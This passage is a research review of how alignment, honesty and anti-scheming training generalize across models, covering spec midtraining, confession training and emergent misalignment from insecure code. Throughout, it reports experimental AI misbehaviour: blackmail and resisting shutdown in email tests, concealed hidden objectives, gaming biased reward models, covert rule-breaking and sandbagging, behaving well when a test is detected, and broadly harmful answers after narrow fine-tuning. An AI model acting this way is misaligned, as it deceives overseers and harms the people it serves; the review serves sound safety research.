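In terms of the formula for a gradient step, these results seem to depend on the direction in which the responses moved the shared parameters. More overlap with the test cannot easily explain them. The near copies resembled the test in both situation and format, so they probably shared more parameters with it than the advice conversations did. Yet when the near copies showed only the right choice, they helped much less than a set of advice conversations one-tenth the size.

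Training on the near copies also helped less outside the three scenarios. It did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader automated audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score on an older version of that audit. A low misbehaviour rate in those scenarios after training on near copies is therefore weak evidence of transfer.

Small changes to the format of the training data also helped. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to chat-based reinforcement learning tasks, but kept the users' requests the same. Although the tools were never useful for the task, the model improved faster on the agent tests than it did with the plain chat tasks alone. The researchers call this effect substantial in their introduction and "small but significant" in their results.

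Training models on a large set of documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller Claude model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness.

### Teaching the principles before the examples

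Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, studied this use of documents in open models. A model spec is a developer's written account of how a model should behave. Their method adds a stage between pretraining and the usual examples:

1. In midtraining, the model learns to predict synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it.
2. In alignment fine-tuning, it trains on chats in which an assistant behaves as the spec describes.

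The method is meant to address the problem that several principles can explain the same examples of behaviour. The researchers illustrated this with a dataset of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordable things or like American culture.

Li and colleagues trained one copy of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on documents that attributed the preferences to affordability, and another on documents that attributed them to pro-American values. They then trained both copies on the same cheese chats. Afterwards, the first copy preferred more affordable items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. None of these topics appeared in the cheese chats.

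The documents could have caused these preferences without any help from the cheese chats. To check, Li and colleagues gave other copies the documents and general chat training but no cheese chats, and the effects were weaker. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and calculated how much the two stages depended on each other:

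interaction = (effect of the cheese chats after midtraining) − (effect of the cheese chats without midtraining)

For Llama, the interaction, meaning the chats' effect after midtraining minus their effect without it, was 0.16 on pro-American values. The interaction would be this large if, for example, the chats raised the pro-American score by 0.20 after midtraining but only by 0.04 without it. Llama showed no interaction on affordability. Of the 12 results for six models and two values, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Baines and colleagues used one training run per condition and had to reconstruct some of the materials. Their results suggest that midtraining can change what a model learns from the same examples, but does not do so reliably.

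The results in agent tests were stronger. Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation and protecting one's own goals, trained two Qwen models on documents about it and fine-tuned them on single-turn chats. They then ran the company email tests, which are long tasks with tools. As a baseline, they fine-tuned the same models on chats with written reasoning about the spec, a method based on OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024). The table shows how often the models misbehaved in the original study and when Baines and colleagues tested the released models.

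| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, original | Qwen2.5-32B, retest | Qwen3-32B, original | Qwen3-32B, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 68% | 67.4% | 54% | 50.9% |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 48% | 47.9% | 14% | 14.0% |
| Midtraining, then fine-tuning | 5% | 3.3% | 7% | 10.7% |

Midtraining helps a lot in Qwen2.5 but only a little in Qwen3. The test's format was newer than its subject, since the spec directly discussed the fear of being shut down that can motivate misbehaviour in these scenarios.

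More fine-tuning data could partly replace midtraining. Li and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning chats from 1,250 to 80,000. Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer chats with midtraining than without it to reach a similar misbehaviour rate. But Qwen3's misbehaviour rate approached zero without midtraining once it had enough chats with reasoning, so training on ordinary chats can sometimes carry over to agent tasks on its own.

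The content of the spec also mattered. After training on a spec that only listed five rules, Qwen2.5 reinterpreted the rules to justify a harmful act in 20% of cases, and Qwen3 did so in 6%. Adding explanations of the values behind the rules reduced these rates to 2% and 0%. A spec of similar length that added more detailed rules instead reduced them to 12% and 2%.

### Rules without examples and conflicting examples

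Baines and colleagues also tested midtraining in an invented world where the model assigns crews to trading voyages. The midtraining documents described a charter with seven rules for choosing a crew fairly. The fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of them, so the other two tested whether the model would apply rules it had only read about.

After midtraining on the charter documents, GLM-4.5-Air followed the two undemonstrated rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% after midtraining on unrelated text. For Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. Both models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, with or without the charter documents. Scores on the two undemonstrated rules fell when the researchers replaced documents that showed models applying those rules with general descriptions of them.

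These results bear on parameter sharing because the two models have different designs. Gemma-3-27B is a dense model, while GLM-4.5-Air is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 12 billion of its 110 billion parameters for each token. The dense model gained less, although the models also differ in size, pretraining and other respects. In the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air through adapters on its attention mechanism. Every token uses that mechanism, so test inputs could not bypass the fine-tuned parameters by using different experts, but the model still broke the undemonstrated rules about half the time.

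Small amounts of conflicting data could undo the effect of midtraining. In another experiment, following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew led to the same answer in all 8,192 fine-tuning examples. When the two later led to different answers, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, and the rate fell to 13%. In chat, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

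The Qwen models from the email tests were somewhat more robust. When Baines and colleagues reversed the behaviour in 2% of the fine-tuning examples, Qwen2.5's misbehaviour rate rose from 6% to 31% with midtraining, compared with 65% without it. With 20% reversed, the midtrained model's rate was no longer lower than the original model's.

Later training does less damage when it does not directly contradict the earlier training. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), models trained for safety and then for helpfulness kept about 84% of their safety gains on simulated tool tasks.

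### Why OpenAI found no average effect on agents

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports less favourable results. The researchers used a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents in which fictional AIs choose a well-behaved action, and another on the same number in which AIs choose a harmful one. Each set contained about 340 million tokens. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

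The documents affected answers to multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, where the three copies scored in the expected order. These questions are close to the training data, because the documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), in which language models wrote them to match particular test questions. The differences were smaller on questions based on a safety textbook. The two sets of documents led to similar scores in most chat tests, and the three copies' average scores on the agent tests did not differ significantly.

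Several differences could explain why Anthropic's researchers had better results:

- **Documents:** OpenAI used stories and reports about AIs choosing between two actions. The documents in *Model Spec Midtraining* explained principles that the model should follow.
- **Safety training:** OpenAI's models had no later examples of good behaviour to build on. Li and colleagues found that neither midtraining nor fine-tuning alone came close to the effect of both in the Qwen models.
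- **Reinforcement learning:** OpenAI rewarded correct answers to technical questions, whereas Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the effects survived reinforcement learning for harmlessness.

A lack of safety training is probably not the whole explanation, since Kutasov and colleagues greatly reduced blackmail by training on documents and then on mostly generic chats. Baines and colleagues provide more direct evidence that reinforcement learning matters. They trained another Gemma model on cases where the cheapest choice also followed the charter. Midtraining raised the rate of following the charter by 34 points when measured after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Versions that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

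The results also depend on the choice of tests. OpenAI's agent tests measured secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding problems. On a version of Anthropic's blackmail scenario, which OpenAI counted among its chat tests, the model trained on good examples behaved better than the one trained on bad examples, so the two companies' results conflict less than the averages suggest.

### Rewarding good behaviour in a few conversations

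OpenAI researchers had more success when they rewarded good behaviour directly. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations designed to test 15 traits, including truthfulness, caution and openness to correction. The conversations covered 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. They also trained a comparison model on only the usual data, with the same amount of computation.

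The model trained with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 tests, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Statistically significant improvements appeared on 30 tests and significant declines on three. The model also improved on a test of deceptive tool use, although the added training had not targeted behaviour during tool use.

In a stricter test of transfer, the researchers limited the added conversations to health. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health, and the average gain across all 19 was 11.3 points. On impossible coding problems, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where 1 is best.

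Jagadeesh and colleagues also reused the conversations from all the domains but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead of the chosen traits. This produced no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, while rewarding the traits improved results on seven. The conversations alone therefore did not explain the gains.

The model's refusal rate also rose, from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. Refusals do not account for all the gains, because the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests in cases where neither model refused.

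### What the comparisons reveal about sharing

As in the tests on unseen languages, the same architecture generalized very differently depending on the training data, so shared parameters alone are not enough for alignment training to generalize. The clearest case here is Qwen2.5-32B, a dense model. Li and colleagues trained it through adapters that every input uses, so the agent tests used all the parameters that training had changed. The model still misbehaved in 48% of cases after fine-tuning with reasoning, but in only 5% after midtraining and fine-tuning.

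The evidence from company models is less direct. Anthropic has not disclosed the architectures of its Claude models, and OpenAI has not disclosed those of o1, its o4-mini-sized model or the model in the beneficial-trait study. If any of these is a mixture-of-experts model, different training data may have changed different experts, and the overlap between those experts and the ones used in the tests may have varied. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, for example, chat training might not have changed some of the experts that the model used as an agent.

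Jagadeesh and colleagues' comparison of rewards is less open to this objection. Both versions trained on the same conversations, so even in a mixture-of-experts model, the prompts would have gone to the same experts at the start of training. The two versions' responses could have diverged later and used different experts, but the different rewards would have caused that divergence.

None of these experiments shows that shared parameters are unnecessary for generalization. In the dense models, every test input used parameters that training had changed, and no experiment reduced this overlap to see whether transfer would weaken.

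### Encoded text and images

Deliberative alignment provides an early example of refusal in an unfamiliar format. OpenAI first had a reasoning model answer safety prompts that included the relevant safety policies. The researchers then removed the policies from the prompts and fine-tuned a model on the reasoning and answers, so that it learned to recall the policies itself. Finally, they used reinforcement learning with a scoring model that had access to the policies.

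In OpenAI's example, a user disguised a harmful request with a simple letter-substitution code. The o1 model decoded the request in its reasoning, compared it with the policies and refused. The encoded text looks nothing like an ordinary harmful request, but decoding it gave the model the same request in plain English. Reasoning can thus turn an unfamiliar input into one that the training covered. In a mixture-of-experts model, reasoning might also activate experts that refusal training had changed and that the encoded text alone would not have activated.

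One example does not show how often this works. OpenAI reported strong generalization to unfamiliar safety scenarios, but its announcement gives no figures for that claim. In the later Qwen experiments, the same training on written reasoning left misbehaviour at 48% in one model and 14% in the other, so its effects can differ greatly between models.

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that use tools to examine images. On three safety benchmarks, the models refused harmful requests less often with tools than without them. The paper attributes this partly to the growing amount of tool output, which makes the original request less prominent, and partly to the models' focus on reporting what the tools found. Showing the models the original request and image again just before the final answer restored some of the refusals. This changed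 no parameters, so in those cases the models could already refuse the request but needed to see it again.

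## Honesty training tested on unseen situations

A developer can usually tell from a request alone whether a model should refuse it, but whether an answer is honest also depends on what the model believes. Suppose two models say that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If the first believes this and the second knows the capital is Canberra, the first is honestly mistaken and the second is lying. Training both to say "Canberra" makes both more accurate but corrects a lie only in the second.

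### Three kinds of honesty

Honesty in the narrowest sense means not asserting what one believes to be false. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures this separately from accuracy and reports that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Training a model not to lie should generalize best to situations where the pressure to lie is similar to that in training. For example, a model that learns not to lie on a company's behalf might still agree with a user's mistaken opinion.

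Admitting ignorance depends on whether the model can detect that it doesn't know something. It might instead learn which subjects came with "I don't know" in training, a shortcut that would fail on new subjects. Few studies test this kind of transfer. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 study in which Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned a model on several tasks to estimate its own uncertainty. The estimates got worse on an unseen dataset but were still decent.

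To report its own misconduct, a model needs information about what it did, the ability to recognize it as misconduct and a disposition to disclose it. Training can strengthen that disposition without giving the model any more information about its own behaviour.

### Training models to admit lies

In late 2025, Anthropic compared honesty techniques on 32 models that were dishonest in different ways. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025*, a research digest, fine-tuning on honesty data unrelated to the tests worked best, raising the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%. Adding certain prompts raised it to 65%.

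Some of the remaining false answers may not have been lies. Cooney, Africa and Irving argue in *Did you lie?* that models trained to be dishonest for experiments often cannot be shown to believe the opposite of what they say. A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green might have come to believe it, and honesty training would then have no lie to correct. They surveyed seven families of such models and, for most of them, found only limited evidence that the models believed otherwise.

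Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested a larger difference between training and use. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In half of them, the assistant gave a wrong answer and admitted the error when asked. In the other half, it gave a right answer and confirmed it.

The researchers then gave the model tasks of 20 to 150 turns, such as booking flights, along with a hidden objective and instructions to keep it secret. When questioned afterwards, the original model always denied having a hidden objective. The fine-tuned model almost always admitted it, and rarely claimed one when it had none. Fine-tuning raised the F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false admissions, from 0 to 0.98. The fine-tuned model also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. However, it pursued the hidden objectives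 as successfully as before.

Some of the confessions may have come from disobedience rather than honesty, since the model had to break an instruction to confess. On a separate test of conflicting instructions, it followed the developer's instruction over the user's in 61% of cases, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this decline contributed to the confessions but was probably not the main cause.

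### Why the model's beliefs matter

Li and colleagues also varied the training data to find what made the admissions generalize. When they trained only on the admissions, and not on the wrong answers before them, the model revealed no details of its hidden objectives on any task. GPT-4.1 already admitted such errors 99% of the time, so there was little dishonesty to correct. An example the model already handles correctly has a gradient close to zero, so training on it changes little elsewhere, however many parameters the inputs share. Training on the wrong answers alone lowered the accuracy of the model's admissions to 72%, which left some dishonesty for the admission examples to correct.

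Another experiment used difficult questions to which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer. One version of the data trained the model to call the correct answer true and its own answer false. The other reversed these labels to match the model's beliefs. Training on the factually correct labels mostly failed to generalize to hidden objectives, while training on the reversed labels restored much of the effect.

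Both versions used the same questions and first answers and differed only in the judgements of those answers. As in Jagadeesh and colleagues' comparison of rewards, a difference in parameter overlap therefore cannot easily explain why one version generalized and the other mostly did not.

### Confessions with a separate reward

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to remove the incentive to lie. During reinforcement learning, GPT-5-Thinking gave its usual answer and then sometimes wrote a confession about whether it had followed its instructions. A judge model rewarded accurate confessions, and this reward did not depend on how well GPT-5-Thinking had done the task.

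After training, the model confessed to misbehaviour somewhat more often in test situations unlike those it was trained on, including ones that tempted it to cheat. But it had already confessed fairly often before training, and the researchers found no deliberate omissions before or after. The improvement may therefore have come from more thorough reports rather than a greater willingness to tell the truth.

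Another of their experiments involved clearer dishonesty. The model learned to trick a weak grader into accepting lines with the wrong number of words, but its rate of confessing to the wrong count rose to about 100%. The confession training took place in the same environment, so this was not a held-out test.

### Behaving well because it is a test

A model might also be honest only because it recognizes that it is being tested. Smith and Chughtai (2025) discuss the concern that a sufficiently capable schemer (a model that hides its real goals) would be extremely difficult to tell apart from a completely honest model by its behaviour.

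In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, taught OpenAI models principles that forbid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately underperforming. They used deliberative alignment, which trains models on reasoning about written policies. Across 26 tests that differed from the training, the o3 model's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

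The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them. They could not rule out that the awareness explained part of the improvement, so the 0.4% may understate how often the trained model would act covertly when it saw no sign of a test. Misbehaviour also persisted under more adversarial testing.

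This objection applies less to Li and colleagues' results in one respect, because their differently trained models confessed at very different rates when asked the same questions about hidden objectives. The ability to recognize a test cannot by itself explain that difference. However, fine-tuning might have taught the model that questioners want confessions, in which case it might not confess to someone who seemed to want something else.

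### Facts that models learned to censor

Ordinary factual questions give a model fewer signs that it is being tested. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) used 90 questions about topics that Chinese developers train their models to censor, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models often answered falsely but sometimes correctly, so they had evidently learned at least some of the facts.

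The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on honesty data unrelated to the sensitive topics in the test questions. In some examples, the assistant answered honestly despite instructions that encouraged deception, and in others it confessed to an earlier deception. The researchers asked each test question ten times and counted a fact as revealed if more answers stated it than contradicted it. The share of facts that Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking revealed rose from 26% to 73%. The training data contained none of these facts, so the model must have learned them earlier. None of the techniques the researchers tried eliminated all false answers.

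It is less clear that the model became more honest in general. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary set of chat examples, also made its answers more truthful, perhaps by weakening the censorship training. Honesty data worked better, which suggests that the content of that data mattered too. But training on Alpaca's questions with answers from DeepSeek made the model's answers less truthful.

In *Models Don't Seem to Be Dishonest in the Way Humans Are*, Africa and Pfau (2026) had Qwen2.5-32B guess the gender of blog authors and explain its reasoning, then trained copies of the model on either its correct or its incorrect conclusions. On the same 90 censorship questions, both kinds of training reduced the use of the Chinese Communist Party's framing by about 14 percentage points. This is another reason for caution, because it shows that a model can become more open about censored topics after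 training unrelated to honesty, or even after training on false statements.

They also trained the model on 34 cases in which it had argued persuasively for the wrong gender. In 74% of these cases, a simple classifier could identify the correct gender from the model's internal activity, so the model was often contradicting something it had encoded. This training slightly increased the party's framing but did not affect how often the model lied under pressure on MASK. Evidently, training on dishonesty in one kind of task does not always spread to others, even in a dense model.

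### An honest reviewer in an adapter

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) put the honest behaviour in an adapter that is off while the model answers. The software then switches the adapter on, and the model reviews its own answer. They tested this on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases of a scoring model and never admit it. One such bias was a preference for mentioning countries' populations. Half the test responses exploited one of these biases.

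| Reviewer | Biased responses detected | Clean responses passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model without the adapter | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Adapter active for the whole conversation | 96.3% | 95.6% | 96.0% |
| Adapter active only for the review | 96.6% | 78.0% | 87.3% |

For the adapters in the table, Dietz and colleagues trained on seven topics, such as jailbreak attempts and influence seeking, and left out sycophancy and everything related to reward hacking. The reviewer therefore generalized to a form of misconduct absent from its training. In tests on Qwen3-14B, reviews were 93.9% accurate on topics in the training data and 90.6% on topics left out.

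Fabricated statistics were an exception, which the reviewer was very poor at detecting unless the training included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may detect when it is acting against a user's interests but not when it has made up a number. If so, training a model to admit misconduct does not teach it to detect when it lacks information.

No published study appears to have varied the architecture to test its effect on the transfer of honesty. The closest comparison is between the last two rows of the table, which differ in when the adapter is active. When the adapter is active for the whole conversation, it also affects how the model processes the request and its own response. The model passes far fewer clean responses when the adapter is active only for the review. But both versions use the whole adapter for trained and unseen topics, so the comparison does not test whether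 transfer weakens as inputs share fewer updated parameters.

Casademunt and colleagues also tested three much larger mixture-of-experts models, including DeepSeek-R1, but used only prompting techniques because the models were too large for them to fine-tune. The results therefore do not show how honesty training would generalize in a mixture-of-experts model.

### Where honesty training transferred poorly

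Transfer was much weaker in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026), in which Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues trained Gemma-3 models to say whether they had lied. They collected lies in 12 settings, trained the models on half the types and tested them on the rest. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random true statement, so guessing scores 0.5. The score rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the trained types but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on unseen types, barely better than prompting without training.

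Adding more varied training data did not help. Detectors trained on one kind of false claim of inability also worked on deliberate underperformance at chess, but those trained on factual lies did not transfer to role play. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the detectors learned the surface features of each setting. They also suggest that a model may be unable to tell why it gave an answer, in which case training cannot teach it to report the reason.

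Dietz and colleagues may have had better results because their reviewer wrote out its assessment and was prompted to look for a particular kind of problem, whereas the Gemma models answered with a single token. Labels in this field are also uncertain. A second check by GPT-5 changed about a quarter of Hopkins and colleagues' labels.

Training against lying itself has mixed results too. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested agents that could deceive customers, for instance about a refund. On held-out situations, Qwen3.5-27B deceived in 21% of cases before honesty training and in 17% to 18% afterwards. Given the uncertainty, the true effect could have been anywhere from a reduction of about 20 percentage points to an increase of more than 10.

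Models may also lack the self-knowledge that honest reports require. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour on nine tests. Even when the models saw the exact test items, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at only 0.24, compared with 0.28 when they predicted the behaviour of capable AI agents in general. Fine-tuning a model on its own record improved narrow predictions but did not transfer broadly. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) is somewhat more encouraging. After self-report training, some models that had learned to lie in narrow situations described the general habit, for example "I give false information", rather than just repeating their training examples.

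Results from a single training run should be read with particular caution. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) started with a small Qwen model that had learned to admit failed attempts at arithmetic puzzles. They then ran the same reinforcement learning 20 times, rewarding only correct solutions. The final models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. In one case, they continued training from the same saved model ten times, varying only the random sampling, and the final admission rates ranged from 11% to 88%.

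The runs varied this much even though they all used the same architecture. The reward did not score admissions, so they changed only as a side effect of training on the puzzles. Use of a neutral phrase, "Thanks for the question", varied just as widely when nothing in the prompt determined it, but became almost perfectly consistent when training tied the phrase to an explicit marker. Dietz and colleagues trained each version of their 70-billion-parameter reviewer only once, and Li and colleagues used a single random seed for their main model. Both groups' training methods differ from Feng and colleagues', so their results may be more stable, but checking this would require repeated runs.

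### Do different kinds of truth share features?

Honesty might transfer more easily if a model used the same internal features to represent truth in every domain. Researchers look for such features with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to separate true statements from false ones using the model's activations. Probes show what information the activations contain, but they don't identify the parameters that produced it or the ones honesty training would change.

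Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained a separate probe on Llama-3.3-70B for each of five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on one kind worked well on the others. But all of them were close to chance (AUROC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the domains together also worked on sycophantic lies, so the domains shared some features in the model that the separate probes had missed.

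Post-training seems to have widened this gap. Probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in the chat version. Both versions have the same architecture, so training can make two kinds of honesty less alike internally without changing how many parameters they share.

Azizian and colleagues found much less in common across seven question-answering datasets. Their probes transferred between sets of general factual questions but not to biology or mathematics, and training on several datasets did not fix this. They describe the probes' directions as nearly at right angles, but they counted any cosine similarity below 0.5, which includes angles as small as 60 degrees. Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosine similarity can hide common structure because most dimensions of the activations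 hardly vary. A version that gives those dimensions less weight predicted transfer between their probes almost perfectly.

The two studies also measured different things. Azizian and colleagues used probes to predict whether the model's answer was correct, which is closer to detecting gaps in the model's knowledge than to detecting lies. A model can give a wrong answer without lying, so a feature that detects lies may not detect such errors.

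Whether a truth probe generalizes also depends on the layer it reads and the data it is trained on. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple statements in early layers mislabeled almost all of the negated versions, while probes in middle layers classified both kinds well. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple facts did better on MMLU, a broad exam, than probes trained on MMLU itself. Failed transfer at one layer, or from one training set, is therefore weak evidence that a model has no general representation of truth.

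A model may encode truth in a general way without that information affecting its answers, so a general representation might not make it honest. When Ying and colleagues pushed activations along directions specific to one domain, the model became more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Pushing along the general direction made performance slightly worse.

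## Small updates that change behaviour everywhere

Training a model to behave badly on one narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated ones. Gradient steps work the same way whether the behaviour is good or bad, so experiments on this effect are also evidence about how alignment training generalizes. The spread is also easy to see in these experiments, because a chat model that starts praising dictators after training on computer code would almost never have done so before.

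### Training on insecure code

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 ordinary programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the model suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for eradicating humanity.

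The original rates depend heavily on the questions. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions afterwards because those questions showed interesting behaviour. Most later studies kept the original scoring method, in which another language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, a cutoff that excludes gibberish.

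Betley and colleagues also trained on the same flawed code, but the requests presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment then largely disappeared, as Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The two datasets contain almost the same tokens, so the amount of parameter sharing cannot easily explain the difference.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training GPT-4o on bad advice in several domains, rather than on code, also made it broadly misaligned, while training on correct advice in the same domains did not. Researchers now often study this effect using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports.

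### How one direction reaches every input

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the effect with a very small update, an adapter of rank one (the smallest possible rank) trained on narrow bad advice. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the result by adding a single rank-one adapter to Qwen2.5-14B, a dense model, and training it on risky financial advice.

In a rank-one adapter, the two thin matrices shrink to a single column u and a single row v. If h is the vector that enters the layer, the layer's output becomes

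Wh + s(v · h)u

The layer multiplies u by a single number, the dot product v · h, and by a fixed scale s (256 in this set-up), then adds the result to its normal output. The adapter therefore adds the same direction to every token's representation, and only the amount and sign vary. For a matrix with 5,120 inputs and 5,120 outputs, the adapter has 10,240 trainable parameters, less than a millionth of the number in Qwen2.5-14B.

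Suppose that u pushes the model towards reckless advice, and that v · h is 2 for a medical question, 1.5 for a question about savings and 0.1 for an arithmetic question. The savings question gets three quarters of the push that the medical question gets, and the arithmetic question gets a twentieth. All three inputs share all of the adapter's parameters, so the difference comes entirely from how the model represents them. To confine the bad advice to medicine, training would have to find a v that responds to medical questions and is at right angles to the representations of all other inputs, which would be hard with a single row.

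Larger adapters can add different directions for different inputs. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained adapters of four ranks for Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code.

| Adapter rank | Misaligned answers | Misaligned answers among those in prose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |

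The last column matters because the models with larger adapters often replied in code, which the test does not count as misaligned. When Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned all the parameters on the same data, the rate was 0.3%. Full fine-tuning therefore spread misalignment the least, when it should have spread it the most if the effect were proportional to the number of shared parameters that training changed.

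Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training with enough freedom can build a separate solution for writing insecure code, while a small adapter has to reuse a direction the model already has. But the pattern does not hold generally. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced misaligned answers about 22% of the time. With insecure code, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the model gave misaligned answers at most about 2% of the time at every rank.

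### What the affected inputs have in common

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (June 2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues measured how narrow fine-tuning changed the representations of different prompts. They call the difference between a prompt's representation before and after training a shift. They found the 128 main directions of the shifts on training prompts, then tried to rebuild the shifts on unrelated test prompts from those directions alone. At the last token of the prompt, the rebuilt shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9 with the real ones.

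Test prompts whose original representations overlapped more with those of the training prompts also shifted more like the training prompts. In a middle layer, a curve fitted to this overlap explained 84% of the variation, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. In the last layer, overlap with the training prompts explained only 26%. The experiment covered three combinations of model and data, all using 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models.

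A similar shift need not be harmful, but in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found a link to behaviour. They took 822 prompts from a public chatbot site and measured how far each lay from the average training prompt in the original model. The farther a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. They reported the layer with the strongest correlation for each model, so the link may be somewhat weaker in practice. Open-ended prompts also lay closer to the advice datasets, which could explain part of the result for those datasets but not for insecure code.

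Both findings match the formula for a single layer, in which inputs with similar activations affect each other more.

Separately trained models also seem to use some of the same components. The attention mechanism has many heads, each of which moves particular information between tokens. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (October 2026), Haseeb and Tahir trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on medical, financial and sports advice. They copied each head's output from a fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original towards misalignment. Three of the 368 heads ranked in the top five for all three copies.

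They then replaced the outputs of each fine-tuned model's top five heads with the original outputs. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 51% to 13% for finance, from 42% to 11% for sports and from 39% to 23% for medicine. Replacing the outputs of random heads from the same layers had little effect. The test used only nine prompts, and all three datasets consist of advice, so the result does not show that a model trained on insecure code would use these heads too.

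Different kinds of fine-tuning data might not cause misalignment through the same direction in a model's activations. Li and colleagues extracted a "misalignment direction" from each of several fine-tuned models by comparing the activations for misaligned and aligned answers. In an Olmo model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost at right angles (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. Format seems to explain part of the difference between directions. When they rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by about half on average.

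### Removing the shared parts before training

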